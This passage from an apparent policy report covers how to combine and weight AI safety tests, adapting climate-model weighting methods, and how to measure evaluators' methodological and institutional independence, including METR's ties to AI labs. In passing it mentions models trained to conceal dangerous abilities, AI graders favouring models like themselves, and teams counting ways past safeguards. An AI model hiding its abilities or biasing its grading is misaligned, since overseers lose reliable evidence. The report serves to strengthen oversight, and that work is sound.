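Official bodies have already moved some way towards this. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* summarises the international network's guidance on defining what a test measures, recording the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, and checking detailed results for errors. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and use their results responsibly. The network's members have reached less agreement on how to test whole AI systems, which include the tools and software around a model, and AISI describes this as an open question.

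Experts outside government have also been working on common practices. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of AI evaluation practices, and its findings were used in a Delphi survey about consensus standards. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The survey is probably the one run by Evals-Consensus, an initiative that took input from people in government, academia, industry and evaluation practice, according to the newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

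Evals-Consensus published its first guidance by June, after the survey and a public consultation. According to *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Evaluators could follow all of these and still write entirely different tests. However, agreement among experts calls for the same caution as agreement among tests, because people with similar training may overlook the same things.

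The monitoring tool in *Evaluation Cards* covers 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models, and it shows systematic gaps in what evaluators disclose. A regulator that required complete reports would therefore learn something new even if evaluators kept using the same tasks.

A common reporting format can also narrow testing, as China's shared list of 31 risks does, because people tend to look for what a form lists. A reporting standard should therefore include space for dangers outside its categories and require evaluators to describe their open-ended testing.

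Reporting results in the same way also doesn't make scores from different tests comparable. Evaluators have to run the tests on some of the same models or include a few common tasks. If a model does equally well on the common tasks in two evaluations but very differently on the rest, the likely reason is that the other tasks differ. A small set of common tasks would therefore provide much of the comparability of an official suite and leave most of the testing budget for different tasks.

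## Weighting tests by performance and independence

When evaluators run different tests on the same AI model, someone has to combine the results into one judgement. Climate scientists used to give every climate model equal weight, a practice they call "model democracy". Many now give more weight to models that match observations and less to models that duplicate others. AI evaluators could weight tests the same way, which would stop anyone from swinging a result by adding near-copies of a test. But this would be a dangerous way to decide whether an AI model is safe, because an average can hide a problem that only one test found.

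### The formula

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, use a formula that they took almost unchanged from earlier work by Sanderson and colleagues. The weight of model $i$ is:

$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

$D_i$ is the distance between the model's output and observations, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between the outputs of models $i$ and $j$. To measure each distance, Knutti and colleagues square the differences, average them and take the square root (the root-mean-square difference). The two $\sigma$ values set how strict the performance and independence parts are. The last step rescales the weights to add up to one.

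The numerator gives more weight to models that perform better, equaling 1 for a perfect match and falling quickly with distance. If $\sigma_D$ is 0.37, a model at distance 0.74 gets about a twentieth of the weight of an equally independent model at distance 0.37.

The denominator is the effective number of copies of the model in the ensemble. For a model with no close relatives, every distance $S_{ij}$ is large and the denominator is about 1. If two models are identical, the distance between them is zero, the denominator is 2, and each gets half the weight. Adding an exact copy of an otherwise unrelated model therefore leaves the average unchanged.

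Researchers still have to decide which observations to judge models by. Knutti and colleagues applied the formula to Arctic sea ice, where weighting all models equally is hard to defend because some simulate almost no September ice today and others simulate more ice in 2100 than the Arctic has now. They scored each model on the average extent of September ice, its trend, monthly temperatures and the year-to-year variation in those temperatures. Under a moderate emissions scenario, the weighted models project a nearly ice-free September by 2100, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The range of the unweighted models was too wide to support a conclusion.

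### Treating one model as the truth

A very large $\sigma_D$ gives all models nearly equal weight, while a very small one gives nearly all the weight to a few. Researchers can't yet check the choice of $\sigma_D$ against the climate of 2100, so they use a "perfect model" test. They remove one model from the ensemble and treat its simulation of the past as the observed record. They weight the remaining models against that record, then compare the weighted projection with the removed model's simulated future. They repeat this for each model.

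Knutti and colleagues chose 0.37, the smallest $\sigma_D$ at which the "true" outcome fell inside the weighted 5–95% range about 90% of the time, as it should. Smaller values gave better predictions of the amount of sea ice on average, but the ranges became too narrow. Choosing the value that gave the best predictions would therefore have made the projections overconfident.

Related models also distort the test, because they can predict each other unrealistically well. When Knutti and colleagues kept only one model per institution, the test suggested a $\sigma_D$ of 0.57, which would widen the ranges by about 20%. They thought this might be too cautious. With a $\sigma_D$ of 0.57, the model at distance 0.74 would get more than a quarter of the weight of the model at 0.37, instead of a twentieth.

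Their results depended much less on $\sigma_S$, which they set at 0.5. In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) chose $\sigma_S$ using repeated runs of the same model, which many centres make from slightly different starting conditions. These runs are certainly copies, so the distances between them show what should count as close. This gave a $\sigma_S$ of 0.54. A very small or very large value switches the independence part off, because the formula then treats all the models as unrelated or all of them as copies, and so doesn't distinguish between them.

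Abramowitz and colleagues warn that a method for weighting climate models must pass the perfect model test, which treats one model as the truth and predicts its results from the others, but could still fail on the real climate. Any bias that all the models share makes them better at predicting one another than at predicting the Earth. The AI equivalent would be to treat one test's results as the truth and predict them from the other tests. If every test used the same weak elicitation, these predictions would be very accurate even though all the tests were wrong.

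### What weighting did to projected warming

Brunner and colleagues applied the method to 33 CMIP6 models. They scored performance on maps of temperature and air pressure from 1980 to 2014, and half the score came from the temperature trend. The table shows projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100. The "likely" range has a 66% chance of containing the outcome.

| Emissions | Unweighted mean | Weighted mean | Weighted likely range | Change in width of likely range |
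|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (SSP5-8.5) | 4.1°C | 3.7°C | 3.1–4.6°C | −13% |
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 1.1°C | 1.0°C | 0.7–1.4°C | −24% |

Weighting lowered the top of the projected warming range but hardly moved the bottom. Performance was the main reason, since several of the models that project the most warming matched the past poorly. The best-scoring model got about four times its equal share of the weight, and the three worst got less than a twentieth of theirs. Kuma and colleagues also found less warming when they weighted models by ancestry without scoring performance.

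Brunner and colleagues tested the independence weighting by adding a copy of a model to the ensemble. When they copied MIROC6, which has no close relatives, its weight fell by almost half and no other model's weight changed. When they copied the German model MPI-ESM1-2-HR, its weight fell by only about 20%, because it already shared its weight with several relatives. Most of the other models that lost weight share components with it, but MRI-ESM2-0 has no obvious connection to it.

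They also checked the whole method by using 27 models from the previous round, CMIP5, as the truth. Weighting typically improved the projections by 12% to 22%, depending on the scenario and period, but made them worse in about 15% of cases. In one of those cases, MIROC-ESM, the method lowered the projected warming based on the model's simulated past, but the model's simulated future was warmer than the unweighted average.

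### The "hot model" problem

Several CMIP6 models warm more than almost any model in CMIP5, and some show more past warming than scientists measured. Hausfather and colleagues (2022) called this the "hot model" problem. Weighting every model equally would raise the average, and anyone who used only a few models could pick hot ones by chance.

The IPCC's sixth assessment report discounted these models. Other researchers, including Hausfather and colleagues, screen out models whose sensitivity to carbon dioxide falls outside the IPCC's likely ranges. The likely range for the transient climate response, the warming by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled, is 1.4–2.2°C. Screening is simple, but it gives no weight to a model just outside the range and full weight to one just inside.

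Discounting hot models is also safe only for some purposes. McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024), in *Does discounting 'hot' climate models improve the predictive skill*, found that the IPCC's approach improved projections of global average rainfall and of temperature in most regions, but that the improvement for regional rainfall was patchy. A model can be too warm overall and still simulate rain well in a particular place. Similarly, a developer's good record at testing for hacking skills is no reason to give its biology tests more weight.

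Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, avoid a cut-off by using Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how probable the observations make it. They used 37 CMIP6 models and observed global temperatures from 2016 to 2024. For each model, they worked out how temperature rises with total carbon dioxide emissions, then measured how much of the observed temperature this relationship left unexplained. With unexplained variance $\hat\sigma_k^2$ and $n$ years of data, the weight is:

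$$w_k \propto (\hat\sigma_k^2)^{-n/2}$$

Since $n$ is 9, a model with twice the unexplained variance of another gets about 1/23 of the other's weight. Seven of the 37 models received almost no weight.

The method projects median warming of 2.67°C by 2100, with a 90% range of 2.12–3.34°C, if emissions follow current trends. Using the IPCC's estimate of sensitivity instead gives 2.39°C, with a range of 1.73–3.16°C. Jiang and colleagues also report more warming than in the unweighted CMIP6 ensemble, whereas Brunner and colleagues found less. The two studies measure somewhat different things but start from largely the same models, so the choice of observations and method can apparently determine whether weighting raises or lowers projected warming. Nine years of a single global average is too little data to support such unequal weights. Brunner and colleagues used 35 years of maps partly to avoid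 giving high weights to models that match one measurement by luck.

The Bayesian study also doesn't adjust for shared code. Jiang and colleagues combined repeat runs of the same model but counted the high- and low-resolution versions of MPI-ESM1-2 as two models. A family with many versions can still be counted many times if they all fit the recent temperatures.

### When weights do more harm than good

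Wrong weights can easily be worse than equal ones. Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* describes a study he and colleagues published in 2010, which combined two systems for forecasting seasonal temperatures. Researchers can check such forecasts against decades of past seasons. An equal average of the two systems beat either one alone. Weights based on 40 years of forecasts did better still, but weights based on less than 20 years did worse than equal ones, because that was too little data to estimate the weights well.

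Choosing the wrong weights can increase error by more than the right weights would reduce it. Suppose two models have independent errors, with variances of 1 and $v$. If the first gets weight $w$ and the second gets $1-w$, the average has error variance $w^2 + (1-w)^2v$, which is lowest when $w = v/(1+v)$. With $v=2$, the error variance is 0.67 with the best weights, 0.75 with equal weights and 1.00 if the best weights are swapped. Compared with equal weights, swapping adds 0.25 to the error variance, three times the 0.08 that the best weights remove.

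The ratio is three to one for any value of $v$, so someone should be more than 75% sure which model is better before choosing these weights over an equal split.

Climate scientists can rarely be that sure about the distant future. Weigel notes that they have few chances to check long-range projections and that approximations that work today may fail in a warmer climate. He concludes that equal weights may often be safer and more transparent, but adds that they aren't truly equal when models share so much. His objection therefore applies much more strongly to performance weights than to independence weights.

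Performance can also mislead when researchers choose a few models instead of weighting all of them. Abramowitz and colleagues cite Herger and colleagues (2018), who found that choosing models by performance alone, without considering how dependent they are on each other, can produce a worse average than choosing them at random.

An invented example with AI tests shows how this can happen. Ten AI models are known to have a dangerous ability. Tests A and B are near-copies and detect it in the same eight models. Test C detects it in only four, but these include the two that A and B miss. An evaluator who picks the two tests that perform best individually gets A and B, which together detect eight models. Either of the other pairs detects all ten, so a randomly chosen pair would detect more than nine on average.

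One remedy is to score the set as a whole. Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026), in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, compare methods that score each climate model separately with methods that choose weights so that the weighted average best matches observations. The second approach automatically accounts for relationships between models, since a near-copy adds little to the match. They say this arguably makes separate independence weights unnecessary. In the AI example, an evaluator who scored pairs would choose C alongside A or B.

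However, Grusdt and colleagues found that this approach tends to understate uncertainty, by an amount that depends heavily on what researchers assume about the weights before they see any data. In *Ensemble optimisation, multiple constraints and overconfidence*, Herger and colleagues (2019) also warn that optimising an ensemble can lead to overconfidence. An AI evaluator who tried hundreds of combinations of tests on ten known models would almost certainly find one that caught all ten, but that combination might do much worse on an eleventh model.

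In the 2018 study, the best set of models changed with almost every decision the researchers made, even the choice of observations for surface air temperature, which is well measured. Models chosen for their average temperature also did well in perfect model tests of the future, but models chosen for their temperature trend did not.

Uncertainty remains even with more elaborate statistics. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (Huang, Hammerling and colleagues, 2020) estimated the dependence between models directly from their output. For 2070–2100, its method projected a mean temperature about 0.8°C lower than the simple average for central North America and about 0.5°C higher for East Asia. But the 90% ranges were 3 to 6°C wide, much larger than either difference.

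Knutti and colleagues recommend that researchers who use weights also publish the unweighted results, explain why the chosen observations are relevant, and check whether the answer changes with other data or time periods. If it does, the weighting is probably too strict. A regulator that combined AI tests should follow the same rules, and should set the weights before seeing a new model's results.

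### Five tests, three of them near-copies

The independence part of the formula is fairly easy to apply to AI. Evaluators would run several tests on the same set of AI models and measure how far apart the results are. Suppose five tests perform equally well. Three are near-copies, with a distance of 0.1 between any two of them, and the other two are unlike anything else. With $\sigma_S = 0.5$, the bottom of the fraction for each near-copy is:

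$$1 + 2e^{-0.1^2/0.5^2} = 1 + 2(0.961) = 2.92$$

Each unrelated test has a weight of 1 before rescaling. After rescaling, each near-copy gets about 11% of the weight and each unrelated test about 33%. The three near-copies together get 34%, compared with 60% if all tests were weighted equally.

The next table shows what happens as the three related tests become less alike.

| Distance between the related tests | Weight of each related test | Weight of each unrelated test |
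|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 27% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 20% |

Weighting tests by independence protects against padding. Suppose two unrelated tests disagree, and one finds a dangerous ability. A developer that wanted a milder verdict could add three near-copies of the test that found nothing. In a simple vote, the share for "dangerous" would fall from 50% to 20%. With independence weights, it would still be about 49%.

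As with error correlation, evaluators should use the tests' errors to calculate the distance where possible. But they need to know the right answers to identify those errors, and also to calculate the performance part of the formula.

### What could stand in for observations

Climate scientists can compare a model with the measured climate of the past, but AI evaluators have no agreed record of what AI models can really do. They could use three substitutes.

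Evaluators can check which tests detect a dangerous ability in AI models that have already demonstrated it. This is the most practical option, but there may be few such models. If a test detects the ability in all ten models tried, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With thirty models, that upper limit falls to about 10%.

Small samples also make it hard to rank tests. Suppose one test misses 20% of dangerous models and another misses 30%, independently. On ten models known to be dangerous, the worse test would do at least as well as the better one about 40% of the time. Even if the better test missed only 10%, this would happen about 19% of the time. Performance weights based on ten models would often fail to favour the better test. The known models will also usually be older, and a test that works on them may fail on a new model.

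If criminals use an AI model to break into a company, every test that rated the model harmless was wrong. Evidence from real incidents is hard to dispute, but it arrives after the damage. It is also one-sided, because a lack of known attacks may only mean that nobody has tried or that investigators haven't noticed. Everyone hopes there will never be such evidence for biological weapons.

In a human trial, researchers give some people access to an AI model, withhold it from others and compare how well they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

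Question-based tests suggest much more danger. On SecureBio's virology test, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra score more than twice the average of the 36 expert virologists. These results don't contradict the trial, because the models are about a year newer and the test measures something different. A written test shows whether a model can answer an expert's question about a failed experiment, but a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly and carry out the advice by hand.

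If regulators treated the trial as their observations, the question-based tests would look inaccurate and the formula would give them almost no weight. That would be a mistake, because a result that isn't significant can hide a real effect. Suppose half of the 153 novices had AI help, and that help raised the share who finished the tasks from 10% (an invented figure) to 20%. A trial of this size would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. Trials are also slow, and developers may have replaced the models by the time the results come out. Evaluators can best use trials to check what a given test score means in practice for a few models, then apply the findings cautiously to others.

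### Averages and alarms

Even with perfect weights, an average would be the wrong way to judge danger. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2010) describes a related problem with rainfall. Models often project large changes but in different places, so the changes partly cancel when averaged, and the real change is very likely to be larger than the average.

Suppose a regulator treats an AI model as dangerous if it can complete 20 of the 32 steps in a cyberattack. The model completes 10 steps on each of three near-copies of a test, and 12 and 28 steps on two unrelated tests. The simple average is 14. Weighting the tests by independence raises it to 16.6, still below the threshold. Yet the model completed 28 steps on one test, so it can exceed the threshold despite the four lower results.

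The performance part of the formula could make this worse because it penalises a test equally for reporting too much ability and too little. If the regulator had recorded that the model could complete only 12 steps, the test that reported 28 would look like the worst of the five and lose nearly all its weight. A reading far above the observations is good evidence of a faulty model in climate science, but a genuine success in an AI test shows that the record was incomplete.

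A safer rule is to review every credible positive result. A result is credible if someone has read the record of the run and confirmed that the model completed the task itself, without finding the answer online or exploiting a bug in the test. Reviewers can then repeat the run, consider what the ability would mean in practice and decide whether to delay the release or add safeguards.

The table compares this rule with two stricter ones. As in the earlier example, five tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. Each is also assumed to wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, independently of the others. In the middle column, a shared defect causes all five tests to miss a dangerous model 10% of the time.

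| Positives needed for a review | Dangerous models missed, independent tests | Dangerous models missed, shared defect | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.03% | 10.0% | 22.6% |
| Two of five | 0.7% | 10.1% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.1% |

If the tests are independent, a majority rule misses about 180 times as many dangerous models as the any-positive rule, but the any-positive rule sends more than a fifth of harmless models to review. That seems acceptable if a review takes experts a few days, but not if every positive result automatically blocks a release for months. Requiring two positives is a reasonable compromise for milder dangers.

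Under the any-positive rule, each extra test can only hurt the developer, so a developer that chooses its own tests will want as few as possible. A regulator that adopts the rule therefore has to set a minimum number of tests and require enough variety among them. If results are averaged instead, the developer is tempted to add lenient tests until the average looks safe.

About 10% of dangerous models escape detection under all three rules for combining results, so none of the rules does much about the shared defect. Independence weights are therefore more useful for choosing which tests to add than for combining scores. A government with money for one more test could calculate how much weight each candidate would get alongside the tests already in use. In the five-test example, a fourth near-copy would get about 8% of the weight and a third unrelated test about 25%. The new test must still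 be able to detect the ability, since a test that never finds anything can also look independent.

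## How to measure evaluator independence

A government that wants a second opinion on an AI model has to check two kinds of independence. Methodological independence means evaluators use different tasks, tools and assumptions, so they don't share errors. Institutional independence means neither the company being tested nor the body that sets the standard influences an evaluator's funding, staffing, selection or publications. No single measure covers both kinds, and every available measure can mislead.

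### A record of shared parts

The easiest measure is an ancestry record, which lists where each part of a test came from. CMIP now requires similar documentation for climate models. For every test, the evaluator would name the questions, simulated environment, software, grader, elicitation method, threat scenario and supplier, with version numbers where they exist. Anyone could then compare two records and calculate the share of parts in common.

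Some entries will be blank because suppliers withhold information or staff don't remember. Suppose two tests share two of the seven parts, differ in three, and the other two are unknown. The overlap is then between 2/7 (29%) and 4/7 (57%). Evaluators should report both figures, because counting unknown parts as different would make tests look more independent when suppliers withhold information.

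Tools also spread between organisations that look separate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations in the cloud. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the release was for others to use, including at least one government unit. An ancestry record would show this link, which would matter if the unit ever checked METR's results.

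A simple count of shared parts treats them all as equally important, although a shared grader is usually more worrying than a shared cloud platform. It also misses undisclosed links. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, so an ancestry record would have listed them as unrelated.

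### Comparing mistakes

A more direct measure is to compare the mistakes two evaluators make when they test the same AI models. A third party must already have confirmed what the models can do, and the evaluators must not know the answers. Some of the models should have hidden abilities, such as a skill that a developer has trained them to conceal.

Comparing evaluators' scores is not enough to show whether the evaluators are independent. More capable models do better on every reasonable test, so two good tests will give similar scores even if their errors are unrelated. In this invented example, two evaluators estimate how many steps of a cyberattack each of five models can complete.

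| AI model | True ability | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 8 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 20 | 24 | −2 | +2 |
| 5 | 28 | 30 | 30 | +2 | +2 |

The two evaluators' scores have a correlation of 0.97, even though their errors are uncorrelated. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the second evaluator was redundant.

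Many evaluators report a verdict instead of a number. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, faced a similar problem when they measured how alike AI models' mistakes are. They started from an older measure called error consistency, which allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree just because both are right. It can be adapted to evaluators. If two evaluators give the right verdict on shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the models, and their mistakes are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share:

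$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

With $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the share on which they actually are both right or both wrong, the excess agreement is:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose both evaluators test the same 40 models, all of which have a dangerous ability, and each evaluator misses it in eight. The expected agreement is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 0.68. If they have six misses in common, they agree on 36 of the 40 models, and $k$ is $(0.90-0.68)/0.32$, or about 0.69. If they have none in common, they agree on only 24 models, and $k$ is −0.25. The lower $k$ is the better result here, because between them the evaluators find the ability in all 40 models.

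Because both evaluators here have the same miss rate, $k$ equals the correlation between their errors and can be used directly in the formula for the effective number. With $k$ at 0.69, the two evaluators are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The organisers should also report the joint misses, here six in 40 (15%), because a regulator needs that figure most and a correlation can obscure it.

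Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore developed CAPA, which counts only matching answers as agreement and also uses each model's confidence. For evaluators, this would help when the verdict is one of several risk tiers. CAPA assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the remaining options, so with four tiers and two evaluators who are each right 70% of the time, the expected agreement is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2/3$, or 0.52. If they choose the same tier 76% of the time, the excess agreement is $(0.76-0.52)/0.48$, or 0.5.

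CAPA assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers. This is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, the only format that Goel and colleagues studied, but much less so for risk tiers. Weak elicitation leads evaluators to assign tiers that are too low, and they will more often be wrong by one tier than by three. Two evaluators working separately would therefore tend to choose the same wrong tier, and CAPA would overstate their similarity.

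Few models have confirmed abilities, which also limits this measure. Even in a sample of 40 such models, six joint misses are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 30%. With ten models and a true rate of 15%, there is a 20% chance of seeing no joint misses.

### When the graders are AI models

Separate evaluators may also share errors because they use similar AI models as graders. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

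In a test of dangerous abilities, a judge that favours the model it is grading would usually overstate the danger, because it would be too generous about whether an attack worked. This favouritism would be more harmful when the judge decides whether a model behaved safely.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency. If this tendency holds for today's models, two evaluators who each pick the best available grader will gain less variety than they might expect from the different brand names. An ancestry record should therefore name the exact grading model, and evaluators should compare the graders' mistakes as well as their names.

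### What counts as too much agreement

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that these findings depend on how one defines independence. Goel and colleagues' baseline accounts for model accuracy but not question difficulty. Two unrelated models will both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so they will agree more than the baseline predicts.

Jo and colleagues added difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is:

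$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ sets the question's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. They subtracted this prediction from each model's actual result and correlated the differences.

The method was tried on two public collections of results, one with 72 models and 14,042 questions (HELM) and one with 451 models and 11,994 questions (a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models). Most models looked strongly correlated before question difficulty was taken into account, but afterward the correlations were far weaker and some were slightly negative.

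A further experiment suggests that the measured correlation depends on which models are included, so this result need not mean that earlier researchers exaggerated the monoculture. Jo and colleagues kept the baseline fixed and varied the models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these did not seem correlated, although they probably share a lot of design and training. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. The same thing happened with 40 simple prediction programs of one type, trained to guess whether a person earns more than $50,000.

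Monoculture is hardest to detect when every model in the sample has the same blind spot, because the method has to infer difficulty from the results. The questions in that blind spot look hard, so the baseline attributes the shared failures to difficulty.

Jo and colleagues also prove that some baseline can make any set of results look independent. An analyst could set each model's probability of success on each question to 0 or 1 to match its actual result, which would leave no agreement to explain. At the other extreme, an analyst whose baseline accounts for no other causes of agreement would find monoculture everywhere.

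They recommend that researchers:

1. choose a varied set of models and questions, and justify in advance what the baseline may explain away;
2. repeat the analysis with every reasonable baseline;
3. investigate the reasons if the answers differ.

In the Hugging Face data, they found two clusters of models that matched who had made the models better than what the models were good at. They concluded that some monoculture exists there, but could not tell whether it exists in HELM.

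The same problem arises with evaluators. Suppose that 20 of the 40 models in the earlier example are easy cases that both evaluators catch. Each evaluator's eight misses then all come from the 20 hard cases, a miss rate of 40%. If the evaluators work independently, they will have an average of 3.2 joint misses ($20 \times 0.4^2$). The expected number under the simple baseline is only 1.6 ($40 \times 0.2^2$), so their excess agreement would be 0.25 despite their independence. With six joint misses, allowing for difficulty lowers the excess from 0.69 to 0.58.

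Whether to adjust for the difficulty of cases depends on the purpose. The adjustment should be made when checking whether two evaluators have copied each other. It should be left out when estimating how often both will miss a dangerous model, because a model that conceals its abilities well is a hard case, and also the one that matters most. Pennell and Reichler faced the same choice when they decided whether to remove the error that all climate models share.

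### Estimating what nobody found

When evaluators search for flaws instead of giving a verdict, the overlap between their lists gives another clue. Suppose one team finds 20 ways to get past a model's safeguards, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team had found. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 15 imply a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so five remain unseen. In general, the estimated total is:

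$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of flaws each team found and $m$ is the number both found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Software inspectors have long used it to estimate remaining defects, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which gives a version that works better for small numbers: $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1) - 1$. For the two teams, it gives 29.5.

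The method assumes that the teams search independently. If they search in similar ways, they will find the same flaws more often, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

| Flaws on both lists | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 300 | 266 |
| 6 | 29 | 50 | 21 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 13 | 22 | 23 | 1 |

A flaw that neither team's method can detect does not affect the estimate. If there were another 30 flaws of a kind that both teams' tools miss, the estimate would still be five unseen flaws, but the true number would be 35. This can easily happen with AI tools. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares AI agents with a conventional code scanner made by the security company Snyk. One set-up of Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws (which let an attacker send commands to a database) in the reference set, but none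 of the flaws involving insecure data transmission. Snyk's own scanner defined the reference set, so the comparison can't show which tool is better overall. But two teams that both relied on that agent could miss a whole class of flaw and still get a low estimate of unseen flaws.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by counting an AI agent's actions from several incomplete logs when the true total was known. In simulations where the logs lost records independently, the 95% range contained the true count about 95% of the time. When losses were a fifth higher among the actions that one of the logs could not record, the range contained the true count only 19% of the time. The range was barely wider in that case, so the problem could not be detected from the result.

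In a live experiment, Theodoro shut down the relays feeding two logs at the same moment, so both logs failed together. The range estimated from those logs alone contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the state the agent left the system in raised this to 269 runs. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because their records were faulty. Counting those as failures would make the higher success rate 90%.) Similarly, a third team of AI testers would help most if its method differed from those of the first two.

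The estimate can also be too high. If one team attacks browsers and the other attacks operating systems, they will find few flaws in common, and the formula will produce an estimate of hundreds more. The estimate also rises if the teams describe the same flaw in different words and it is counted twice. When teams have searched the same areas with similar tools, the estimated total is best read as a minimum. Organisers can check the estimate by planting a few flaws of different kinds beforehand and seeing which ones both teams miss.

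### Ties to the tested company

Measuring institutional independence requires knowing who pays the evaluator, where its staff have worked and may work next, who chose it, and who can stop it from publishing. METR is the most disputed case. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi 2026, Axios) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see existing safety groups as too close to the leading companies. People at METR have faced this criticism, as well as criticism for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded a lot of work on AI risk.

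Curi describes two ties. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and it has said that it takes no funding from frontier labs. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

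The replies answer part of the criticism. The date of the appointment rules out a board seat during the investigation, but any later work on OpenAI would still involve a family tie. Refusing the companies' money does not address friendships or careers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

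Evaluators may still have good reason to hire from the labs. Barnes, METR's founder, says METR's job includes judging companies' increasingly complex safety arguments, so it needs people who might otherwise work at those companies. An evaluator without such staff would look more independent but might miss more problems.

### Money, selection and publication

METR is fairly independent of developers' money but has financial links to two public bodies that shape official testing. It depends on donations and can't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free access to the companies' models. It also receives money from AISI and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control. Its links to these public bodies would matter if a government used METR to check whether an official test was any good.

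Apollo Research, by contrast, generally charges the organisations it works for a market rate, refuses payment that depends on the result, and keeps staff out of evaluations in which they have a financial interest. A record showing only whether the tested company paid the evaluator would count against Apollo and leave out METR's free access, so it should also include the amount and conditions of any payment or free access.

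The questions on a disclosure form matter too. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, under which evaluators state whether staff on an evaluation also work for the tested company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who recently left such a company or are discussing a job with one. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the answer on the disclosure was still "No". By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

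Ties to a competitor can bias an evaluator against the company it tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz approves of the choices but thinks the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One of the four is Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in it in 2025. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI also chose all four assessors, which is itself a tie, because an evaluator may hope to be chosen again.

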